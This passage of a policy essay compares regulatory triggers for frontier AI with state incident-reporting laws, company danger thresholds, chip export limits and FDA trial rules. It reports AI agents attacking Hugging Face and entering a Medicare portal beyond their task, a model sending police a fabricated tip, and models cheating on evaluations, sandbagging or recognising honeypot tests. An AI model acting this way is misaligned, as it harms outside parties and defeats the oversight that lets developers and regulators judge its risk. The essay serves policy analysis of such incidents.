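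- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Hundreds of agents cooperating to attack a real company is strong evidence of danger. But the law gives no baseline from which to measure the increase.

A duty to report is therefore arguable but not clear. If the duty arose, and if OpenAI's finding of 20 July counts as the discovery, the deadline was 4 August. OpenAI could argue that on 20 July it knew only that its agents had probably attacked somebody, and that it learned of any deception later. Under the wording that New York and Illinois have adopted, the 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July, but only if the facts known on 20 July already supported a reasonable belief in every element.

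New York's original act would have covered the attack much more easily. The National Law Review explained at the time that the act's examples of a safety incident included autonomous behaviour by a frontier model. An attorney general would not have had to prove deception, but would still have had to argue that the attack was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which MultiState gives as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

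Under the federal guidance, by contrast, the attack is clearly a control incident, because nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face and doing so went beyond the limits of their task. The agencies published their definition of a control incident three months after the attack.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the government agency Services Australia runs. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. According to the TechRadar piece, the report came 84 days after the breach, so the agents gained access around 18 June.

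SB 53 was again the only state law in force, and again there is no public sign of injury or massive property damage. The sensitivity of a health-insurance system makes little difference because the statute does not list loss of privacy among the harms, so even the theft of millions of medical records would not count by itself.

The deception clause might apply if an agent concealed the access from OpenAI, but not if the company simply hadn't looked at its logs. Either could explain why the access stayed hidden for so long. Even if an agent did conceal it, someone would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Based on public information, the argument for a duty to report is weaker here than for the Hugging Face attack.

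Suppose, though, that the event did qualify. The deadline would then depend on the day in August on which OpenAI learned of it.

| If OpenAI learned of a reportable incident on | A 72-hour deadline would end on | California's 15 days would end on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 4 August | 16 August |
| 26 August | 29 August | 10 September |
| 31 August | 3 September | 15 September |

A report on 10 September would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline whatever the date. All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so none would have made OpenAI notice it sooner, and a company that monitors its agents poorly can report an incident months after it happens and still comply.

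A report to California also might not have reached Australia. None of the three laws requires developers to notify the victim. California and Illinois allow officials to send reports to their own legislatures and governors, the federal government and state agencies, but do not mention foreign governments. New York refers to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. New York's act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so an unreleased model on servers elsewhere could fall outside it. SB 53 has no such express limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

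Under the federal guidance, the Medicare access counts as a control incident if the agents went beyond their task without being instructed to, but not if somebody planted commands that led them to the portal.

### What officials did instead

The public doesn't know whether OpenAI reported either event to California. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and the anonymised summary due on 1 January 2027 may not identify the company. The official responses that became public came from bodies that could act without a defined incident.

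The most prominent is the investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, that disclosure cannot have triggered the investigation, though it may have changed what investigators looked for.

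The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice can be unfair if it is *likely* to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency can therefore act on a risk before harm occurs, which most of the state definition does not allow. But developers get less warning, because the test does not specify how many escaped agents would make a practice unfair. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face or Services Australia would count as consumers.

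Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill would not cover developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon.

NIST is still working on the definitions. It plans to revise its general guide to incident response and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also plans to examine what an AI incident report should contain.

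### Acting after harm, and counting near-misses

The objection that incident triggers come too late largely holds for the three state laws, which require death, injury or catastrophe in every case except deception. It is less persuasive against incident triggers in general, because a harmful event can also be a warning. The attack on Hugging Face harmed one company, but a regulator with the power to act on it could still have prevented a worse attack on a hospital or a bank.

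Regulators could act earlier still by responding to near-misses, which appear to be plentiful. According to the TechRadar piece, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. Its author, whose company sells security services, estimates the likely total at more than 80. The difference may come partly from undisclosed cases and partly from different ideas of what counts as one case. A regulator would have to define a case before it could use the total.

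Ordinary cybersecurity has the same difficulty. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, of Leiden University, describe a near-miss as a potentially successful attack that someone or something stops just in time, but they find it unclear which events qualify. They sort near-misses by whether a human or a system intervened, and whether actively or passively. These distinctions would greatly affect a count of AI incidents. An engineer might stop a few escaping agents in a year, while a firewall could block thousands of forbidden connections in a day. If each counted equally, the total would consist almost entirely of firewall blocks.

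Raw totals also mislead because companies run different numbers of tests. If one company reports 10 near-misses in 10,000 runs and another reports 20 in 100,000, the second has twice as many near-misses but a fifth of the rate. The rate also depends on how closely each company checks for incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar. A company with weaker monitoring might never have found the tip, which would have made its record look better.

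A high incident count is therefore a better reason to examine a company than to recall its model, since the threat of a recall would discourage companies from looking for incidents. A regulator could, for instance, inspect any laboratory whose agents had reached outside systems three times in a quarter. Victims can often confirm such events from their own logs, so this trigger would depend less on what the developer chose to notice. California, New York and Illinois will all collect incident reports, but none of their laws attaches any consequence to the number a company files.

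## Danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies have produced the fullest public record of findings about whether a model is dangerous under a written standard. Several have published "if-then" commitments, which say that if tests show a model has capability X, the company must have safeguard Y in place before going further. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a known poison unless filters block such help. The company chooses the capability and the safeguard, runs the tests and decides whether the model has met the condition.

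### OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking

OpenAI first published its commitments in December 2023. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework is aimed at disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, far more than the 50 casualties or billion dollars in California's definition.

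A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention
- devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

The prescribed response is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

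To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it fixes beforehand. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can order a closer study by human experts or outside testers. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company has a good deal of discretion within this published standard, because the scores are only part of the evidence and the framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

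The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped two lower levels, Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that these levels helped outsiders compare the capabilities of different models, even if they had no practical use inside the company.

### From "cannot rule out" to a designation

OpenAI expected its models to become much better at hacking. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into systems, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that the company had begun to plan as though every new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

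On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It tightened security around the model, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

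The formal designation came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the main evidence:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training.
- The company therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
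- In exercises led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's account into full control.

This is strong evidence of skill, but OpenAI still had to decide that it met the definition. The definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, while the examples cover only browser software and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that the same skill would work on, say, the control software of a power station. *Path to Astra* also paraphrases the definition as requiring that no person guide "each step", which is easier to satisfy than no human intervention at all. OpenAI took the cautious option and applied the label. A company that wanted to avoid it could have used the same wording to argue that two or three systems are not "many".

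OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September with restrictions. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities at first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, the general version refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses other filters and monitors. The company concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the framework's test for release, but the framework gives no figure for what is sufficient.

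### Whether the halt clause worked

In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay to its research. *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, so an incident prompted at least part of the slowdown.

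The framework's instruction to halt development is hard to apply to these events. If it takes effect only when OpenAI formally finds that a model is Critical, it took effect on 1 September, in the same post where OpenAI declared the safeguards good enough for release, and the designation led to no new general halt. If the instruction already applied when OpenAI could not rule the level out, the company should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI can reply that it imposed new requirements before restarting the large run, and that stopping everything would also have stopped work on safety. The August and September posts describe many individual controls, but no Critical standard that an outsider could use to check whether OpenAI had met the condition for resuming.

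OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached this level. The company was still planning that update on 18 August, so it designated Astra under the existing version.

### How "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof

Normally, whoever wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the restriction applies unless somebody shows that the product is not dangerous. Suppose evaluators believe there is a 20 percent chance that a model meets the Critical definition. They would not restrict the model if the standard were "more likely than not", but on the same evidence they would restrict it under a "cannot rule out" standard that counts anything under 5 percent as ruled out.

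Ruling something out can take a surprising amount of testing. In this invented example, the evaluators start with a 30 percent suspicion that a model has a dangerous skill. Their test detects the skill 80 percent of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. If the model fails to show the skill, the remaining probability is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 7.9 percent

which is still above 5 percent. A second, independent test with the same result would lower it to about 1.7 percent. But if both tests would miss the skill for the same reason, such as a poor set of tools for the model, the second result adds nothing. OpenAI accepts a version of this problem in its framework, which treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

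The reversal makes sense when the losses from the restriction are small compared with the possible harm, as in the break-even calculation. Isolating an unreleased model more strictly takes some of the developer's time and money but doesn't deprive customers of anything. OpenAI applied the weaker standard of proof to that step and gathered more evidence before it designated the model. A regulator that wants to withdraw a model already in use has less reason to reverse the burden of proof. A law that used the phrase would also need to define what testing is enough to rule out a danger, because an agency that had done no testing would be unable to rule out any danger.

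OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes putting more of the burden on developers. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

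### Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanied their release, nevertheless states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Both statements can be true. A model might help a state laboratory produce a known agent faster without helping it invent a new one. But the company had to judge where significant help ends and help with a novel weapon begins, and it could not read that boundary off a test score. The conclusion also depends on which question the company asks. If Anthropic had asked whether it could *rule out* CB-2, as OpenAI asked about Astra and the Critical level, it would have been much harder to answer confidently after finding that the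 model gave significant help to capable attackers.

The result might also differ under another company's thresholds. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry covers models that help novices make known weapons. Its Critical level covers models that help experts develop highly dangerous new weapons, or that can carry out the whole process of making a weapon by themselves. Evidence about well-resourced attackers is little help in judging whether a model helps novices, and it supports a Critical finding only if it also shows that the model meets one of those two conditions. A regulator would have to translate the two companies' findings into a common set of attackers and weapons before comparing them.

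### How reliable the tests are

Even with an agreed definition, small choices in scoring can change test results a great deal. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. Counting these attempts as failures gives the lowest estimate, and counting them as successes gives the highest. A law with a 40-hour threshold would cover the model under the highest estimate but not the lowest.

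There is no obvious right way to score a model that cheats on a test. The model has not shown that it can do the work, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But finding an unexpected way around a barrier is also a hacking skill, so for a cyber threshold, cheating may be evidence of danger.

Small samples add more uncertainty. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated attack on a network ten times, and the model completed it three times. With so few attempts, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and ten independent attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success if the success rate is 30 percent, and about an even chance if it is 7 percent. OpenAI defines Critical by what a model "can" do and states no success rate, so it is unclear whether one success in ten would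 be enough.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's framework calls one form of this "sandbagging", in which a model performs significantly differently in a test than under real conditions. The framework's remedy is either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capability. For example, if a model solves 40 percent of the tasks and evaluators think it may have failed another 25 percent on purpose, they would treat its score as 65 percent.

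A model that can recognise tests may look better behaved than it is. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built "honeypots", tests that give a model very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI treats this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning more inclined to do what its developers intend. That may well be right, but a model that recognised the honeypots would produce the same result, and *Path to Astra* does not report how often Astra suspected a test. OpenAI cautions that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions.

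Evaluators can look for such suspicions in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when it writes out its intention to cheat. The method depends on the model continuing to write down its thoughts honestly, so the company says it also measures how far monitors can rely on this reasoning.

The Critical threshold concerns only what a model can do, whereas the honeypots tested what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to attack. Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but behaved better in the honeypot test. OpenAI classed GPT-5.6 Sol only as High, and the attack on Hugging Face happened before the company had placed any model at the Critical level. A regulator that relied on capability alone would have ranked these two models correctly for misuse by criminals but perhaps wrongly for the risk of an agent escaping.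 OpenAI itself concluded in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

### Thresholds that their authors can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

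One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, leaving the world no safer. But competition was always going to be strongest when a pause would require the greatest sacrifice, so Anthropic removed the pledge before it could have the effect people valued it for. A company can keep such a promise for years while it requires no sacrifice, then change it when it begins to matter. Outsiders could learn from the old text what Anthropic intended at the time, but they could not use it to hold the company to that intention.

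OpenAI's framework has a clause with a similar purpose. If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than a general exception for competition, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

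Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as a whole, most of which dates back to 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. Updating a standard that old after a serious attack is sensible, but it also lets the company change how it defines those thresholds just when they begin to constrain it. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the 2025 text was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally did not say how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

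California's SB 53 slightly limits companies' freedom to set their own thresholds, because its fines make a large developer's published promise enforceable while it stands. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match that law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. General law may also apply to what companies say about safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Neither SB 53 nor general law stops a company from later publishing a weaker promise.

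### What a regulator could adopt

Regulators could borrow much of the wording and procedure in these texts, but they would have to fill in what the companies left to their own judgement. The table uses OpenAI's framework, which is the more detailed example.

| Part of the framework | Why it is useful | What a law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Danger described as a task, such as writing exploits without human help | It stays meaningful when a benchmark becomes too easy | How many systems, how often the model must succeed, and how much human help is allowed |
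| Tests at the model's highest settings, with few refusals and the best available tools | A developer cannot pass by testing a weakened version | The minimum effort that testers must spend |
| Separate reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Officials can tell a dangerous model from a badly protected one | A duty to file both, and somebody outside the company to read them |
| Help measured against the tools available in 2021, for the High level in biology and chemistry | A series of small improvements cannot slip through one at a time | A date for reviewing the baseline |
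| Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | It ties release to the risk that remains after protection | A failure rate or another stated level of assurance |
| Lower safeguards if a rival has none | It recognises that one company cannot remove a risk alone | Approval by the regulator before the change |

The fixed baseline would have changed the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic judged that the jailbreak added almost nothing compared with other current models, but it might have added a lot compared with the tools of 2021. The 2021 baseline is better for deciding whether a whole class of models needs safeguards, though comparing with current models is a better way to judge whether a withdrawal would prevent harm.

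A regulator would also have to replace the company as the judge of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The independence of OpenAI's internal review is in question. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. The four organisations' reports could give an agency evidence it doesn't have the staff to collect itself. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the terms,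 so a law would need to guarantee their access and let them publish unwelcome findings.

OpenAI now wants common thresholds for the whole industry. On 30 November it proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before they build anything more powerful. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for shared rules. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. To mark the stages of progress, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

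perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that always gave it 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, so lower is better.

Perplexity is a plausible screen because it takes little compute to measure and does not require observing a model do something dangerous. It tracks capability more closely than training compute does, because the score reflects improvements in training efficiency. The test texts would have to stay secret so that no model could train on them, and the scores would need a common unit because models divide text into pieces of different sizes. Perplexity would also miss some improvements, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary prose.

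## Published thresholds in chip export controls and drug trials

The laws on frontier AI models are too new to show how well a published trigger lasts, but two other American regimes have longer records. The US government has published performance limits for AI chip exports since October 2022, and manufacturers have repeatedly designed chips to stay below them. For decades, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had 30 days to review a new drug trial, which may then begin unless the agency objects.

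### The chip limits of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced that it would require a licence for sending the most advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed one only if it reached both of the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022):

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its processing performance was 4,800 or more. This figure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

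A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so one limit can cover chips built for different kinds of arithmetic. BIS also set a limit on data exchange because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly share results. BIS would review most applications with a presumption of refusal, so most buyers in China could not get a chip over both limits.

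Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had about $400 million in quarterly sales to China at stake. It altered its two main products for that market (Fortune, 2023). The A800 was an A100 whose link to other chips was slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its other key specifications stayed the same or nearly the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit (Euronews, 2022). The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

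Opinions differed on how much the slower link reduced the chip's value. An analyst quoted in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* called it a significant downgrade for data centres that rely on thousands of chips. BIS, as quoted by the Georgetown research centre CSET, came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its view gained support when the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, partly by arranging the work so that the chips had to exchange less data.

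### How the A800 passed one rule and failed the next

BIS revised the limits in October 2023. It dropped the test of data exchange, the one Nvidia had designed around, and added "performance density", which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-centre chip needs a full licence if it has either

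- a performance of 4,800 or more, or
- a performance of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

The A800 carries out 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an area of 826 square millimetres, so

performance = 312 × 16 = 4,992

density = 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.0

The first rule required a licence only for chips that reached both 4,800 for performance and 600 for data exchange. The A800 was above the performance threshold but below the data exchange threshold, so it needed no licence. The chip did not change, but it needed a licence under either of the second rule's tests.

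The table applies both rules to four of Nvidia's chips, using their published specifications.

| Chip | Performance | Link (gigabytes per second) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

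The first rule controlled only chips that met both its performance and link-speed thresholds. The H800's performance was more than three times the limit, but the chip escaped control because its link speed was below the threshold.

CSET suggests that BIS introduced a performance density threshold because officials worried about Chinese companies buying weaker chips in larger numbers. Lowering the performance limit to 1,600 for every chip would also have covered old data-centre products and ordinary gaming chips. Performance density separates modern designs, which do more computation per square millimetre, from older ones.

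The revised rule also has a middle tier, for data-centre chips with

- a performance of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or
- a performance of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

An exporter can send these chips to China after notifying BIS, which has 25 days to review the sale with other agencies and say whether it may go ahead. Gaming chips with a performance of 4,800 or more get the same treatment, and weaker ones are exempt. To tell a gaming chip from a data-centre chip, officials ask whether the maker "designed or marketed" it for data centres. According to CSET, they look at the chip's features and the company's public advertising, so officials still have to use judgement in applying a mostly numerical rule.

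Even the numerical thresholds needed interpretation. After the first rule, companies told BIS that a chip's performance could be calculated in several ways, and BIS agreed that its instructions were inadequate and rewrote them. One company complained that only a few specialists could understand the rule, and that others would stop legitimate sales to be safe. BIS denied that the rule was so complex but simplified it.

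BIS had also put the first rule into effect before taking public comments, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. It therefore learned of some problems only after companies had to comply, but the comments gave it a way to correct them.

### Letters when the published figures lagged

Commerce has used letters to Nvidia at three points when its published figures did not yet cover the chips that worried it.

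On 26 August 2022, six weeks before it published any numerical thresholds, the US government first required a licence to export the A100, the H100 and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both performance and data transfer speed. It cited the risk of military use in China and Russia. The published rule then applied a similar test to every manufacturer's chips.

The second letter, on 23 October 2023, made the new licence requirement effective immediately for Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. The revised rule would otherwise have applied from 17 November, and the letter did not change the rule's test.

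The third concerned the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the 2023 limits. Its performance of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which the middle tier began, and its density of 2.9 was below the alternative limit of 3.2. But it had very fast memory, which helps a trained model generate text, and neither limit measured memory speed. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports, but the H20 still did not need a licence. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed one, as did any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two.

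The letters were clearly faster than published rules, since the A800 was on sale for about a year before a published rule covered it. The first two letters also did little harm to predictability, because a general rule followed the first within weeks and already existed when BIS sent the second. The H20 letter was harder to foresee because Nvidia had met every published limit before it lost the right to sell the chip without permission. Still, Nvidia learned from the letter which chip was covered and which properties made it a concern, which is more than Anthropic learned from the Fable 5 letter.

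### Chip policy in late 2026

The published limits determine who has to apply for a licence, but whether the government grants one has changed with its policy. It allowed some H20 shipments from August 2025 and small quantities of the H200 to designated Chinese customers from February 2026, according to Nvidia's account in Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, so a chip far above the limit could reach China a year after the government had stopped one below it. The H200 shipments brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

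Meanwhile, Chinese companies had found another way around the limits. They could not buy the best chips, but they could rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. BIS responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The H100 and H200 each count for 15,832, so the limit is

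12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

which agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule combines the capacity of data centres that share work through digital links. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether their sites count as linked. As the rule is worded, a company with 700 H100s for Chinese customers at each of two unconnected sites would stay under the limit.

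BIS can still deal with such cases by sending an individual party a letter saying that its chips present an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted data centre. That party then needs a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The regulation thus contains both the published figure and the power to send letters. It also puts pressure on data centres to disclose their customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knows it needs a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

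The figure only starts a decision, because BIS will review applications case by case. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not specified the factors it will consider. BIS also did not fully control the text. Its own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

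BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. Its 2023 rule barred sending chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting out their computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now reads the phrase as having covered rentals since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past conduct contestable. If BIS is right, companies that found no ban in the published text were breaking the law for three years. Companies get little warning from a published rule if the agency can later adopt a reading that few people expected.

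The November rule also removed an export control on AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration had published a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Its removal leaves published figures for chips and data centres but none for models, so the next developer to receive a letter like Anthropic's would have no numerical limit to consult.

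### Key lengths in encryption controls

The encryption limits that De Mooy cites as a precedent for AI have a mixed record.

A key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message. A key with *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the 1990s, American companies could export software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, while stronger products faced much tighter controls. Netscape, an early browser company, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad.

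The 40-bit limit became outdated. In January 1997, a graduate student used a network of ordinary computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke one in less than three days with a machine built for the purpose. The weaker products protected foreign users poorly, and some web software still supported the weak export methods in 2015, when researchers exploited them.

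The government eased the limits in stages and removed most restrictions in 2000. The rules still use 56 bits as a boundary for common kinds of encryption. For many stronger products, a company sends BIS a classification request and may export to most destinations 30 days later, even if BIS has not answered.

Encryption therefore supports the case for publishing a figure, but it is less encouraging about how long that figure remains sensible.

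### Why the chip rules do not transfer easily to models

BIS can take a chip's performance from the highest value its maker claims in a manual or brochure. An AI model has no equivalent specification, because its abilities depend on its tools, its instructions and any later training. If the A800's performance had been as uncertain as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the chip could have been above or below almost any useful limit.

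Designing a product to stay below a limit also restricts its capability more reliably for chips than for AI models. The A800's link was slower for everyone who bought it, but a model that scores just below a capability limit may have failed some tasks on purpose, or a user may be able to restore the missing skill with a little further training.

An outdated threshold would also do more damage in frontier AI regulation than in chip export controls. A year of A800 sales gave Chinese companies more computing power than BIS wanted, but each shipment added only a little, and BIS could stop further shipments. Correcting a threshold could not undo the publication of a dangerous model's weights.

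### The 30-day rule for drug trials

A company or university that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first files an "investigational new drug" application with the FDA. The application includes the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of how the drug is made, and the plan for the trial. Under part 312 of the federal drug regulations, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application if the agency has not responded, or earlier if the agency agrees.

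The FDA can stop the trial with a *clinical hold*, either before it starts or at any time afterwards. For a first trial in humans, section 312.42 lists five grounds:

1. The trial would expose people to an "unreasonable and significant risk" of illness or injury.
2. The doctors running it lack the necessary training and experience.
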